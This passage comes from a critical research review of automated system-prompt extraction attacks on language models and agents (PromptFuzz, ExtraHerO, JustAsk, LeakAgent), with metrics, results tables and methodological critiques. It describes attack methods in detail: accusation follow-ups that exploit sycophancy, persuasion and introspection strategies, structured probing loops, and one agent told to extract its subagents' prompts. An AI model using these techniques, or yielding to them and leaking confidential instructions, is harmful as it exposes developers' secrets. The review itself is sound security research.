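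Every reduced version of PromptFuzz still did far better on this task than GPTFuzz's 35.3%, so no single component explains PromptFuzz's lead. The components may partly substitute for one another. Few-shot examples, for instance, could help a poor seed produce good mutants, which would make seed ranking less important.

In output hijacking, by contrast, removing either seed ranking or early termination lowered the best query's success rate by about 34 points, to well below GPTFuzz's 52.7%. The researchers describe these two components as the most important, but that conclusion rests mainly on the hijacking results and may not apply to extracting a secret.

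### An access code is easier to check than a system prompt

PromptFuzz's oracle for message extraction searches the response for the access code, which is fast and takes little compute. It would hardly ever report a false success, because the codes are arbitrary strings that a model is very unlikely to produce by accident. It could miss a code that the model had altered, for instance by spelling it out.

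However, a query can pass this check by extracting only the access code, without revealing the rest of the system prompt. The 64.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often PromptFuzz would recover a full system prompt, which Nie and colleagues measured separately. To test real applications, Yu and colleagues replaced "access code" with "system prompt" in six of their best queries instead of running a new search.

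A full system prompt is much harder to check, even when the true text is available. Zheng and colleagues compared their extraction of Grok's system prompt with the version that its developer, xAI, had published, and found a semantic similarity of 0.89. This would fall just short of the 0.9 threshold that Das and colleagues use, although the extraction had correctly identified several specific features of the original. A fuzzer needs a rule for such cases to select which mutants to keep.

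Jailbreak researchers have the same difficulty. Sun and Karafili, in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, could not easily verify at scale whether a response had met a harmful goal. They instead guided their search with a guard model's rating of how harmful the exchange was, the similarity between the query and the goal, and a small bonus for words such as "certainly", which often appear when a model complies. In their evaluation, they counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. A search guided by these indirect measures can favour queries that score well without achieving what the attacker wants. In a system prompt attack, it could favour a query that makes the model invent a convincing set of instructions.

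A yes-or-no oracle also works only because PromptFuzz has many defences to test against. One response shows only success or failure, but 150 responses give a success rate, and the search can treat a rise from 10% to 15% as progress. Against a single live application, every query would score zero until one worked, so the fuzzer could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. An attacker would need either a similarity score, which requires a known system prompt, or other guidance, such as the wording of the target's replies. PromptFuzz does not use that wording, because GPT-3.5 writes each new query from the seed and the examples, without the response to the previous query.

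## Refinement by a reasoning model: ReAct-Leak and ExtraHero

In refinement by a reasoning model, the attack model uses the wording of the target's replies, which PromptFuzz ignores, to choose its next query. A refusal to discuss "instructions" calls for a different query than a reply that reveals half the prompt and then stops. The attack model keeps revising its query until it seems to have the whole prompt or the query budget runs out. Its weights don't change, so it improves only because its input includes the record of earlier attempts.

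Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct in 2023 as a general method for agents that use tools. The agent alternates reasoning with actions. In an attack, each action is a query and the target's reply is the observation that follows. Jailbreak researchers built similar loops. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced PAIR, which aims to use few queries and has one language model rewrite a jailbreak in response to the target's answers. Tree of Attacks explores several rewrites at once and drops unpromising ones before they reach the target. Li and colleagues point out that a jailbreak either works or doesn't, whereas an extraction has to reconstruct a long text. A response can therefore be partly right, and the next query can ask for the rest.

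### What a single follow-up message can do

A follow-up message can be very effective even if it ignores the model's reply. *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models in a question-answering application. Each system prompt contained task instructions and two short documents on news, finance, law or medicine. In the first message, the attacker asked an ordinary question and added a request for the hidden text. In the second, the attacker accused the model of forgetting to comply and repeated the request. The accusation was meant to exploit sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give way when a user challenges them.

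The average success rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. For GPT-4 it rose from 1.6% to 99.9%, but for Google's Gemini Pro it rose only from 28.7% to 43.2%. To find out what caused the increase, the researchers tried different versions of the two messages in a smaller test.

| First message | Second message | Average success after the second message |
|---|---|---|
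| Question only | Accusation only | 21.0% |
| Question and request | Request repeated | 47.2% |
| Question only | Accusation and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Accusation and request | 86.5% |

Asking again without the accusation raised success from about 17% to 47%, and the accusation added another 39 percentage points, so persistence accounts for a good part of the effect. The accusation worked best when the model had received an earlier request.

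Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak of either the instructions or the documents as a success, so their headline figures cover more than system prompt leakage as usually defined. The pattern is much the same for the instructions alone, which the closed models leaked in about 10% of conversations after the first message and 79% after the second. The true increase may be larger, because in a small sample checked by people, only 64% of the leaks that the automatic test reported after the first message were real, compared with 96% after the second.

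These models are several generations old. The researchers wrote the follow-up in advance, so their result is evidence that continuing the conversation helps, but not that reasoning about the reply does. A reasoning attacker should at least be able to beat this two-message script.

### ReAct-Leak: refinement on known prompts

Nie and colleagues built ReAct-Leak, a GPT-4o attacker that serves as a baseline for LeakAgent. Comparing the two helps show whether changing the attack model's weights is worth the expense.

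ReAct-Leak searches offline, which suits refinement poorly because the loop's main advantage is that it can adapt to a particular target. What GPT-4o learns from a reply during the offline search, such as that a target tends to refuse direct requests, may not apply to the real application. ReAct-Leak therefore tests how well GPT-4o writes reusable queries, and a live attacker built from the same parts could do better or worse.

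The label "GPT-4o with ReAct" also leaves several settings unspecified. GPT-4o could be given only the target's response, or also the response's similarity to the true prompt, which an offline attacker can calculate. It could refine a query against one system prompt or evaluate it on many. The number of rounds also matters, because a long record of failed attempts may keep a model close to its first approach. Anyone rerunning the comparison needs to check these settings, since a weak baseline would make LeakAgent look better than it is.

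### ExtraHerO: filling in an outline of the hidden prompt

ExtraHerO, which Li and colleagues built for complex applications and agents, runs its search against the live target. It relies on developers tending to structure long system prompts similarly. The attacker starts with a template that has slots for the role, task, input format, workflow, output format, available tools and any constraints. This template is the first version of the hypothesis, the attacker's running guess at the hidden prompt.

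ExtraHerO's first stage works on the whole template and produces a rough draft. The method then splits the draft into parts, which Li and colleagues call semantic anchors, and refines them one at a time, with a budget of *T* rounds per stage. It adds each recovered part to the draft before starting the next, so later queries can refer to facts that have already leaked. A final step combines everything into one prompt.

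Li and colleagues argue that this order helps because language models tend to stay consistent with their context. A question that correctly names one of the application's tools looks more like a continuation of the conversation than an attack. They also suggest that such questions draw the model's attention to the relevant part of its system prompt, but their experiments measure the extracted text, not attention.

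Two components write and read the messages. The probing agent writes each query, and the analyst interprets the reply. If *qₜ* is the query in round *t* and *yₜ* is the reply from the target *A*, one round consists of

$$y_t = A(q_t), \qquad (g_{t+1}, h_t) = \text{Analyst}(q_t, y_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = \text{Prober}(q_t, g_{t+1}).$$

Here *hₜ* is the updated hypothesis and *gₜ₊₁* is the text gradient, a written comment on what the hypothesis still lacks. The name comes from neural network training, where a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. A text gradient similarly indicates, in words, how to improve the hypothesis.

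The analogy is weaker here than in ordinary prompt optimisation, where a developer can compare the model's output with a known correct answer. The analyst can't see the hidden prompt, so it compares the hypothesis with the template instead. Its comments can therefore identify gaps in the outline but not confirm that a completed part is correct.

The probing agent responds to the comment with one of six kinds of query. It can ask about the prompt's components, the number of items in a list, the details of one item, how something is used, or the steps of a process. In the sixth kind, called an orthogonal break, the agent abandons the current line of questioning but keeps what the attacker has already learned.

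### One round on an invented prompt

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant has this system prompt: "You are the booking assistant of a small hotel. Ask for the dates before quoting a price. Use check_rooms to find free rooms. Offer 10% off only if the guest mentions a rival hotel." After a few rounds, the analyst has noted that the recovered workflow seems incomplete and that the tool's name is still missing. The probing agent chooses a query about the process, and the target describes how it handles a booking.

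| Part of the template | Hypothesis before the reply | Hypothesis after the reply | Text gradient for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Booking assistant for a hotel | No change | Nothing missing |
| Workflow | Asks for dates, then gives a price | Asks for dates, finds free rooms, then gives a price | Any conditions that affect the price |
| Tools | Something that finds rooms | check_rooms | The tool's parameters |
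| Constraints | Empty | Empty | All constraints |
| Input format | Empty | Empty | The whole format |

The comment on prices gives the probing agent a good reason to ask about them in more detail, which could reveal the discount rule. A random rewrite of the previous query would turn to prices only by chance.

The last row shows how the template can mislead the attacker. This system prompt has no input format, but the analyst will keep reporting one as missing. If the probing agent keeps asking for it, the target may eventually make one up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst can keep using a wrong outline, which leads the probing agent to ask for instructions that don't exist.

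### When to stop and when to start again

A third component, the evaluator, watches for this problem. After each round it calculates how many new words the hypothesis has gained:

$$IG_i = \frac{|T_i \setminus T_{i-1}|}{|T_{i-1}|},$$

where *Tᵢ* is the set of distinct tokens in the hypothesis after round *i*. If a hypothesis with 40 distinct tokens gains 10 more, the score is 0.25. If it then gains only 3, the score falls to 3/50, or 0.06. The evaluator also measures the cosine similarity between each text gradient and the one before it, to see whether the analyst keeps asking for the same things.

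It applies two rules to the most recent rounds. If the comments have stayed similar and every gain is small, it stops, because the attack seems to have found all it can. If the comments have stayed similar but at least one gain is large, it restarts the search. Li and colleagues take this combination as a sign that the target is inventing text. They got the best results with limits of 0.15 for the gain and 0.90 for the similarity.

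The restart rule can't distinguish invented text from an unusually good leak. If an agent has 20 tools and the analyst keeps asking about them, a run of truthful answers will also contain many new words while the feedback stays steady. ExtraHerO would then interrupt one of its most productive runs. The restart message also tells the probing agent that responses have been repetitive and no new details have appeared, even though many new words are what trigger the restart. Repeating a query in a fresh conversation and comparing the answers, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be a more direct check for invented text.

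### Results on a chatbot

Li and colleagues first tested ExtraHero on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts. The simplest described a role in about 100 tokens, and some from commercial services ran to 4,000 tokens or more. GPT-4o wrote the simpler prompts using templates, which may have favoured an attack that also begins with a template.

The researchers compared ExtraHerO with five other attacks. The naive attack asks directly for the instructions, and RememberTheStart (RTS) supplies a likely opening for the target to continue. The other three, output2prompt, PRSA and T-GPS, try to infer the system prompt from the application's ordinary answers. Like ExtraHerO, T-GPS uses text gradients, but it does so to improve its guess at the prompt.

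Li and colleagues propose the structural keyword matching (SKM) metric used in the table. A language model lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as the system's role, its tools and its domain concepts. SKM is the percentage of those terms that appear in the extracted prompt. Sentence similarity is a form of embedding similarity. All scores are out of 100.

| Attack on GPT-4o | ROUGE-L | Sentence similarity | SKM |
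|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 18.3 | 49.8 | 16.5 |
| RTS | 19.8 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| output2prompt | 2.9 | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| PRSA | 8.7 | 62.6 | 4.8 |
| T-GPS | 9.1 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| ExtraHerO | 16.5 | 75.1 | 30.9 |

ExtraHerO recovered the most structure, but both direct attacks scored higher on ROUGE-L. Their scores also varied much more from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 points, compared with 12 for ExtraHerO. This suggests that a direct request sometimes gets a near-verbatim copy but often gets nothing, while ExtraHerO more reliably produces a partial reconstruction in different words. An attacker who wants the exact text could therefore try the direct request first.

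Some of ExtraHerO's lead over the attacks that infer the prompt may come from its greater access to the target. It could choose a new question after every reply, while Li and colleagues used a single introductory question for PRSA and T-GPS and four questions for output2prompt. None of the five rival attacks uses fuzzing or reinforcement learning. The researchers also left out the two-message script, although they cite the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

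A separate test, which added ExtraHerO's components one at a time, gives better evidence for refinement itself. The refinement loop alone raised sentence similarity from 28.9 to 75.0 and SKM from 1.0 to 17.1. Adding either the separate stages or the evaluator to the loop lowered SKM slightly, but adding both raised it to 21.5. So refinement provided most of the improvement. The smaller differences are harder to trust because sentence similarity was 75.03 in all three incomplete versions, which is surprising because the system's output normally varies between runs.

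### What the new metrics miss

SKM is less sensitive than ROUGE-L to shared filler words, but it only measures how many of the target prompt's keywords an extraction includes and does not penalize invented content. One target prompt described a warehouse bot with three tools for checking stock, reordering and predicting demand. ExtraHerO recovered every keyword and scored 100, but its version also told the bot to consider eight matters that the original never mentions, including supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. A competitor who copied the extraction could not tell which instructions were real.

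Sentence similarity has a different weakness. It can be high even when a reply leaks little of the prompt. On the same prompt, RTS got a reply saying that the bot lacked the information to answer. That reply scored 82.9, only slightly below ExtraHerO's 85.2, because the bot had put it in the report format that its prompt required. The reply leaked that format but none of the tools or rules.

Li and colleagues also measure functionality, by asking ten general questions to a model with the true prompt and to one with the extracted prompt. ExtraHerO's reported lead on chatbots was only 2.3% on this test. The lead may be small because general questions, such as what the assistant can be used for, don't touch the detailed rules that ExtraHerO recovers. A rough description may also be enough to copy much of a simple chatbot's behaviour.

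The third kind of metric, adversarial utility, measures how much an extracted prompt helps with a later prompt injection. The injection succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with the one from ExtraHerO, but the two requests were also worded differently. With the text from output2prompt, which contained almost none of the structural keywords, the injection still succeeded 40.7% of the time. At least 27 of the 63 percentage points gained therefore seem to come from the new wording, or from having any text on the right subject, rather than from knowing the system prompt.

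Sternak, Runje and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach*, use a team of cooperating agents to probe the target. Borrowing from cryptography, they call a system safe if an attacker can't tell it apart from a copy whose prompt lacks the sensitive information. This test would catch a leak through paraphrase or behaviour without a similarity threshold. It works well for an access key, because removing the key shouldn't change the answers. But if the instructions themselves are the secret, removing them changes the application's behaviour, so a useful application could hardly ever pass.

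### Results on agents

Li and colleagues tested six agents, all running on GPT-4o, that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers by reading the screen and choosing actions. They put attack queries on web pages as visible text, and the agent typed its reply into a field on the page, where the analyst could read it. The attacker therefore got free text as well as clicks, which is more than an outsider would get from many agents.

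| Agent | Sentence similarity: ExtraHerO | Best rival | SKM: ExtraHerO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 82.5 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 0 |
| AppAgent | 82.5 | 65.4 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| BrowserUse | 86.2 | 71.6 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| SeeAct | 78.0 | 68.4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Agent-S | 86.8 | 63.8 | 34.6 | 8.7 |
| UFO | 79.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 | 3.3 |

The similarity scores make the extractions look more complete than they were. On SeeAct, ExtraHerO scored 78.0 for similarity but found only 4% of the keywords. Li and colleagues attribute this to SeeAct's very long tool descriptions, which the compact extraction mostly left out. The naive attack scored 52.6 for similarity on AppAgent, although the example output in their paper only repeats an instruction from the attack page.

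ExtraHerO still found more keywords than any rival on five agents and tied with T-GPS on BrowserUse. Its extracted prompts also reproduced the agents' actions best, with a reported average improvement of 34.3%. This is much stronger evidence of a useful extraction than the chatbot result, because a plausible description isn't enough for an agent to choose the right action.

In the comparison, PRSA's scores on SeeAct are identical to its scores on MobileAgent in all six columns. This looks like a copying error, so the best rival's similarity score on SeeAct may be wrong. Under the threat model, a refusal ends the attack as a failure, but in the agent experiments the attacker started a new session after a refusal and continued the attack. The results therefore apply to a persistent attacker who controls a page that the agent keeps visiting.

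### Does a directed search need fewer queries?

Li and colleagues contrast ExtraHerO with random fuzzing and criticise earlier optimisation attacks for needing many queries. This implies that ExtraHerO needs fewer, which is plausible because a reply that names a missing tool can save many blind attempts. But they report neither the number of queries ExtraHerO used nor the value of *T*, so their experiments can't confirm it. They also list reducing the number of queries as future work.

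ExtraHero has one initial stage and one for each of the template's seven parts, which gives a rough upper limit of 8*T* queries if restarts count towards the budget. If *T* were 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 80 queries per application. PromptFuzz used 150,000 queries in its main search, nearly 2,000 times as many.

That comparison is misleading, however, because PromptFuzz finds queries that work against many defences and that an attacker can reuse, while ExtraHerO has to start again with each application. At 80 queries per application, ExtraHerO would reach 150,000 after 1,875 applications. PromptFuzz's search can also run on the attacker's own account, where it cost about $30, but all of ExtraHerO's queries go to the real target. An attacker with five prepared queries would send that target far fewer messages and would be harder for its operator to notice.

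Whether refinement saves queries thus depends on how many applications the attacker targets and whether practice queries count. A direct test would run a fuzzer and a refiner against the same unknown prompt and count the queries each needed to recover a given share of it. Nie and colleagues come closest to this by giving ReAct-Leak and PromptFuzz the same query limit, but only in offline searches.

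## JustAsk: an agent that chooses strategies on the live target

JustAsk also adapts to the live target, but it keeps a running record of which kinds of query have worked. Zheng and colleagues released it in January 2026 as a code agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs. The agent reasons about each reply, as ExtraHerO does, and turns outcomes into numbers that guide later choices, as a reinforcement learner does. Its weights never change, and it stores everything it learns in written notes and a table of success rates.

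The idea came from a trial with Claude Code. The main agent disclosed its system prompt as soon as the team asked, but the subagents refused to disclose theirs. The team then told the main agent to use an extraction strategy on the subagents, and they disclosed their prompts too.

### The 28 strategies

JustAsk has 14 strategies that take a single message and 14 that take several. Zheng and colleagues also group them by why they might work. Structural strategies change the form of a request so that it no longer resembles requests a model has learned to refuse. Persuasive strategies exploit the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to follow restrictions.

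| | Structural | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Six, including role play, translation and asking for a particular output format | Eight, including appeals to authority, urgency, flattery and introspection |
| Several messages | Seven, including distraction with ordinary tasks and a gradual change of subject | Seven, including a small request followed by larger ones |

Introspection, the most useful of these in practice, asks the model to reflect on the guidelines that shape its behaviour.

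In each attempt, the agent ranks the strategies, considers what it knows about the target, writes the messages and holds the conversation. It then compares the extracted text with text from other attempts and updates its record. People chose all 28 strategies and wrote examples for each, although Zheng and colleagues say that JustAsk needs no handcrafted prompts. The agent selects and combines the strategies and decides how to word them.

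### The upper confidence bound

Choosing a strategy is what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler who faces a row of machines with unknown odds has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. JustAsk uses a standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB), which is also how PromptFuzz chooses its seeds. Each strategy *s* gets the score

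$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The constant *c*, which Zheng and colleagues set to √2, controls how strongly the formula favours strategies the agent has rarely tried.

Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. It has tried one strategy six times and succeeded in half of them, so that strategy scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. It has tried another once and failed, so that one scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15. The agent picks the second strategy because one failure is weak evidence against it. If the second strategy fails twice more, its score drops to 1.29 while the first strategy's rises to 1.41, and the agent goes back to the first.

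The formula can't score a strategy that the agent has never tried, because $n_s$ would be zero. The usual remedy is to try every option once before applying the formula, but JustAsk is limited to 20 attempts per model, too few to try all 28 strategies.

A more serious problem is that the published pseudocode starts each target with an empty record and stops at the first success. Whenever the agent has to choose a strategy, every earlier attempt on that target has failed, so all the success rates are zero. The formula could then only favour the strategies the agent had tried least, and the agent would never learn which ones work.

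The released code for *JustAsk* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appears to carry experience from one target to the next. According to its README, the agent attacks models one after another and keeps its statistics throughout. It also keeps written rules about what has worked and checks them when it starts on a new model. Attacks on later models therefore draw on earlier attempts as well as the 20 allowed for each model.

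Even with statistics that carry over, the UCB formula probably didn't determine most of the choices. If the agent had tried each strategy once before repeating any, its first 28 attempts would have used 28 different strategies. Yet Zheng and colleagues list introspection as the main method for 33 of their 41 models. They also report that the agent always began with a single-message strategy. They attribute this to UCB, but the formula doesn't favour short conversations. The agent's own judgement or its written rules may have mattered more. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare UCB with random choice or a fixed order, so its contribution is unknown.

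### Consistency in place of the true prompt

JustAsk can't compare a response *u* with the secret prompt, so it compares responses with each other. Self-consistency is the similarity between two responses to the same strategy. Cross-consistency is the similarity between responses to different strategies. JustAsk measures both with embeddings and averages them:

$$C = \frac{\text{sim}(u_{s,1}, u_{s,2}) + \text{sim}(u_{s}, u_{s'})}{2}.$$

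An extraction counts as a success if *C* is at least 0.7. This check should catch fabrications that vary between responses, but two vague answers on the same subject can also pass. Zheng and colleagues explain the score with an example in which both responses name the same developer, claim to be helpful, honest and safe, and mention refusing harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which the researchers treat as a high-confidence success. Most commercial assistants would probably describe themselves in much the same way, whatever their system prompt contained.

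### Results on 41 models

Zheng and colleagues tested JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many developers. The models, released between December 2024 and January 2026, included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-codex. All 41 reached the 0.7 threshold, 85% of them on the first attempt.

An attempt can contain several turns, each a message and a reply. The 12 closed models took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for the 23 models with open weights and 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes, which are existing models that other developers have trained further. Perplexity's Sonar Pro refused direct requests but described its working rules after the agent gave it other tasks as a distraction. GPT-5.2-codex was among the most resistant, and one extraction took 11 turns.

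The 100% success rate depends heavily on the threshold, which Zheng and colleagues set after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The lowest score among the 41 models was 0.715, just above the threshold. The success rate would fall to 90.2% at a threshold of 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

It's unclear how many models went through the full check. According to the caption of the detailed results table, the team recorded self-consistency for two models and cross-consistency for 32, but the table gives both scores for all 41. Even a success on the first attempt must have needed further queries to produce a consistency score, so the 85% can't mean that one query was enough to find and confirm a prompt.

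The researchers, however, graded the extraction as verbatim for only one model (2%), strong for 12 (29%) and weak for 28 (68%). A strong extraction describes specific rules and how they rank against each other. A weak one, which still counts as a success, contains only the model's basic identity and general principles such as honesty and avoiding harm, most of which an attacker could have guessed.

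### Was there a system prompt to extract?

In their plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Zheng and colleagues write that JustAsk recovered the hidden instructions nearly every time. This assumes that each model had hidden instructions, which is far from certain for a model reached through an API, the connection developers use to build their own applications. The developer normally supplies the system prompt, so if an attacker using the API supplies none, there may be nothing to extract.

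When JustAsk questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its identity and principles but denied having a document that it could quote. Zheng and colleagues recorded this as a partial success and continued until they got a fuller description. The denial may have been true, because Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that updates to the system prompts it publishes for its Claude apps do not apply to the API.

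Some developers do add hidden text to API requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed prefix that reminds the model of the company's safety policy. When JustAsk tested the next version, Grok 4.1 Fast, the reply contained a policy block with its formatting tags. This was the only verbatim extraction among the 41 models. If xAI kept the prefix in the new version, Grok may have been one of the few models in the test with substantial hidden text to copy.

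OpenAI also seems to add hidden text, though much less. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer, which the model couldn't have learned in training. It also gave the date when he supplied his own system prompt. Another user's extraction suggests that the hidden text contains only the date and a few settings for the length and format of answers. Willison couldn't confirm the wording, but the extracted text looks nothing like the rules and refusal templates that JustAsk reported for GPT-5.2-codex. At the end of an 11-turn conversation with that model, the agent asked for a complete template under the pretence that it was fictional. Zheng and colleagues say that the result mirrors the real prompt, but they didn't have the real prompt for comparison, and the model may have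 made up a template as the agent requested.

A model may also answer consistently because it learned the content in training. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. According to Willison (2025), he generated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. The document would have passed any consistency check as a leaked system prompt, but an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company had used it in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that the version Anthropic later published was more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. JustAsk tested the same model, so consistent descriptions of Claude's principles are poor evidence that the model read them from its input.

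The false identities in the results also suggest that many answers came from training. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) gave the wrong developer at least once. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gave its developer as StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on the strategy. Its consistency score was still 0.77, so the extraction counted as a success. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that included other models' outputs. That is plausible, but if training can supply the wrong developer's name, it can also supply the rest of the description.

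### Checks against known prompts

Zheng and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that models might invent their instructions. One is that the extracted prompts have the structure that research on instruction hierarchies would predict. They say that 91% contain explicit rules about which instructions take priority, but their detailed table marks such rules for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if all five Claude Code agents had them, the total would be 17 of 46, or 37%. The agent also often asked about priorities directly, so finding them in the answers isn't surprising.

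Comparison with a known prompt is much better evidence, but known prompts are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits Anthropic and xAI with publishing system prompts and finds no such transparency for frontier systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The 0.89 match with Grok's published prompt is therefore useful, although Grok disclosed its instructions freely and may not be typical.

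The researchers also tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They planted known system prompts behind four models and measured both scores at three points in each conversation. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average consistency and the second is the similarity to the planted prompt.

| Model | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.87 |
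| GPT-5.2 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between the two scores, though the 12 pairs in their table give about 0.985. Both figures are less impressive than they look because the pairs come from only four models and both scores rise as each conversation goes on. That shared rise alone would produce a strong correlation.

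The table also suggests that the threshold of 0.7 is too low. Claude's consistency was 0.70 in the middle of the conversation, when its similarity to the true prompt was only 0.58. For tests with a known prompt, the *JustAsk* README classes a similarity of 0.6 or less as a failure and requires 0.7 for success. None of the points with a consistency below 0.80 reached that 0.7. By that standard, the 73.2% of models that had a consistency of at least 0.80 would be a more sensible estimate than 100%, though it still assumes that those models had system prompts.

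The content of the planted prompts weakens this check further. Each contained the identity and guidelines that JustAsk had already extracted from the same model, so the model's usual description of itself could match the planted prompt without using it. The final consistency scores for Claude and Gemini are within 0.01 of those from the 41-model test, which used no planted prompts. A better control would run the same attack without a system prompt and compare the answers with the planted text. Zheng and colleagues don't report this control, and they used the same kind of prompts to test defensive instructions.

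Claude Code provides the strongest support for JustAsk because it certainly has system prompts, and they are long and specific. Zheng and colleagues compared the prompt they extracted from the Explore subagent with text that others had recovered by decompiling the software, and found a similarity of 0.94. In March 2026, two months after the extractions, a misplaced file exposed Claude Code's source. The project page *System Prompt Open* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extracted prompts matched the source with 85% to 95% accuracy. The table lists the figures for each agent from the project's *System Prompt Open* README alongside the consistency scores in the original paper.

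| Claude Code agent | Consistency | Reported accuracy | What the extraction got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.90 | 95% | Missed one forbidden command |
| Plan | 0.91 | 93% | Embellished the output format |
| General-purpose | 0.94 | 90% | Missed an instruction to complete the task fully |
| Main | 0.95 | 85% | Missed two whole sections |

The team graded its own extractions and doesn't explain on either page how it calculated the percentages. But the errors are specific enough to be credible, and an attacker would learn a great deal from prompts this complete. The success is weaker evidence for JustAsk's method of choosing strategies, since the paper lists single-message introspection as the method for all the Claude Code agents.

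The four agents rank in exactly opposite order on consistency and extraction accuracy, with the main agent the most consistent and least accurate, and Explore the reverse. Four agents with similar scores are too few to establish a trend, but one possible explanation is that a model can leave out the same sections every time, so its answers agree with each other but are incomplete.

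## The three approaches under one query limit: success and cost

Nie and colleagues ran the one direct comparison of fuzzing (PromptFuzz), refinement (ReAct-Leak) and reinforcement learning (LeakAgent). They allowed each the same maximum number of queries to the target model. They also built LeakAgent and chose how to set up the other two, so the details of the test matter as much as the scores.

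### How the test worked

The researchers grouped the prompts in their public collection by embedding similarity and assigned whole groups to either the 88 search prompts or the 58 test prompts, to keep near-duplicates out of the test. This separates the prompts by subject but not by form. The examples in the paper are all a paragraph or less and open by asking the model to act in a role, such as a novelist or a translator. A query that suits this form would do well on the test prompts too, but might do worse on a long commercial prompt.

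Each method's five best queries ran ten times on each of the 58 test prompts, producing 2,900 responses per target model. The best response determined the score.

Taking the best response raises the score of an attack that works only occasionally. If each run of a query independently has a 10% chance of extracting the whole prompt, ten runs have a 65% chance of at least one success. The scores below therefore reflect what an attacker can extract by trying repeatedly.

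The comparison also included two other attacks. One used 11 handwritten queries from earlier research and needed no search. The other was PLeak, which needs access to the weights and so could run only on the three open models.

### Scores on six models

None of the six target models is newer than July 2024. Each cell gives the average WES, followed by the average ROUGE score. The last row gives the unweighted average across the six models.

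| Target model | Handwritten | PromptFuzz | ReAct-Leak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.569 / 0.598 | 0.252 / 0.330 | 0.615 / 0.611 | 0.718 / 0.716 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.706 / 0.729 | 0.795 / 0.784 | 0.744 / 0.731 | 0.784 / 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.448 / 0.541 | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.568 / 0.514 | 0.806 / 0.686 |
| GPT-4o | 0.471 / 0.522 | 0.655 / 0.612 | 0.599 / 0.562 | 0.745 / 0.767 |
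| GPT-4o mini | 0.311 / 0.376 | 0.392 / 0.456 | 0.498 / 0.540 | 0.640 / 0.655 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.489 / 0.432 | 0.527 / 0.510 | 0.512 / 0.532 | 0.530 / 0.551 |
| Average | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.68 |

LeakAgent has the best average on both measures. These are similarity scores, although the paper's discussion calls them "attack success rate", so the 0.745 for GPT-4o doesn't mean LeakAgent extracted three out of four prompts.

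The results table in Nie and colleagues' paper contradicts their claim that LeakAgent did best on every model by both measures. On Llama 3.1 70B, PromptFuzz scored higher on WES, and LeakAgent came third on ROUGE. LeakAgent beat the handwritten queries by only 0.001 on ROUGE, so by that measure an attacker would have gained almost nothing by using it instead of the free handwritten list. On Claude 3 Haiku, LeakAgent beat PromptFuzz by only 0.003 on WES.

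The table has no confidence intervals, but the number of test prompts gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If scores varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 58 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.04. Using the same prompts for every method removes some of this noise, but differences of 0.003 or 0.011 are still far too small to interpret. On the other four models, LeakAgent led the next-best method by 0.09 to 0.15 on WES, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of prompts.

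Nie and colleagues acknowledge that LeakAgent's training is sensitive to the random seed, the number that sets its random choices, and that some runs fail. They don't say whether the table reports a single run, an average or the best of several. An attacker who trained LeakAgent once might do considerably worse than the reported results.

### Fuzzing against refinement

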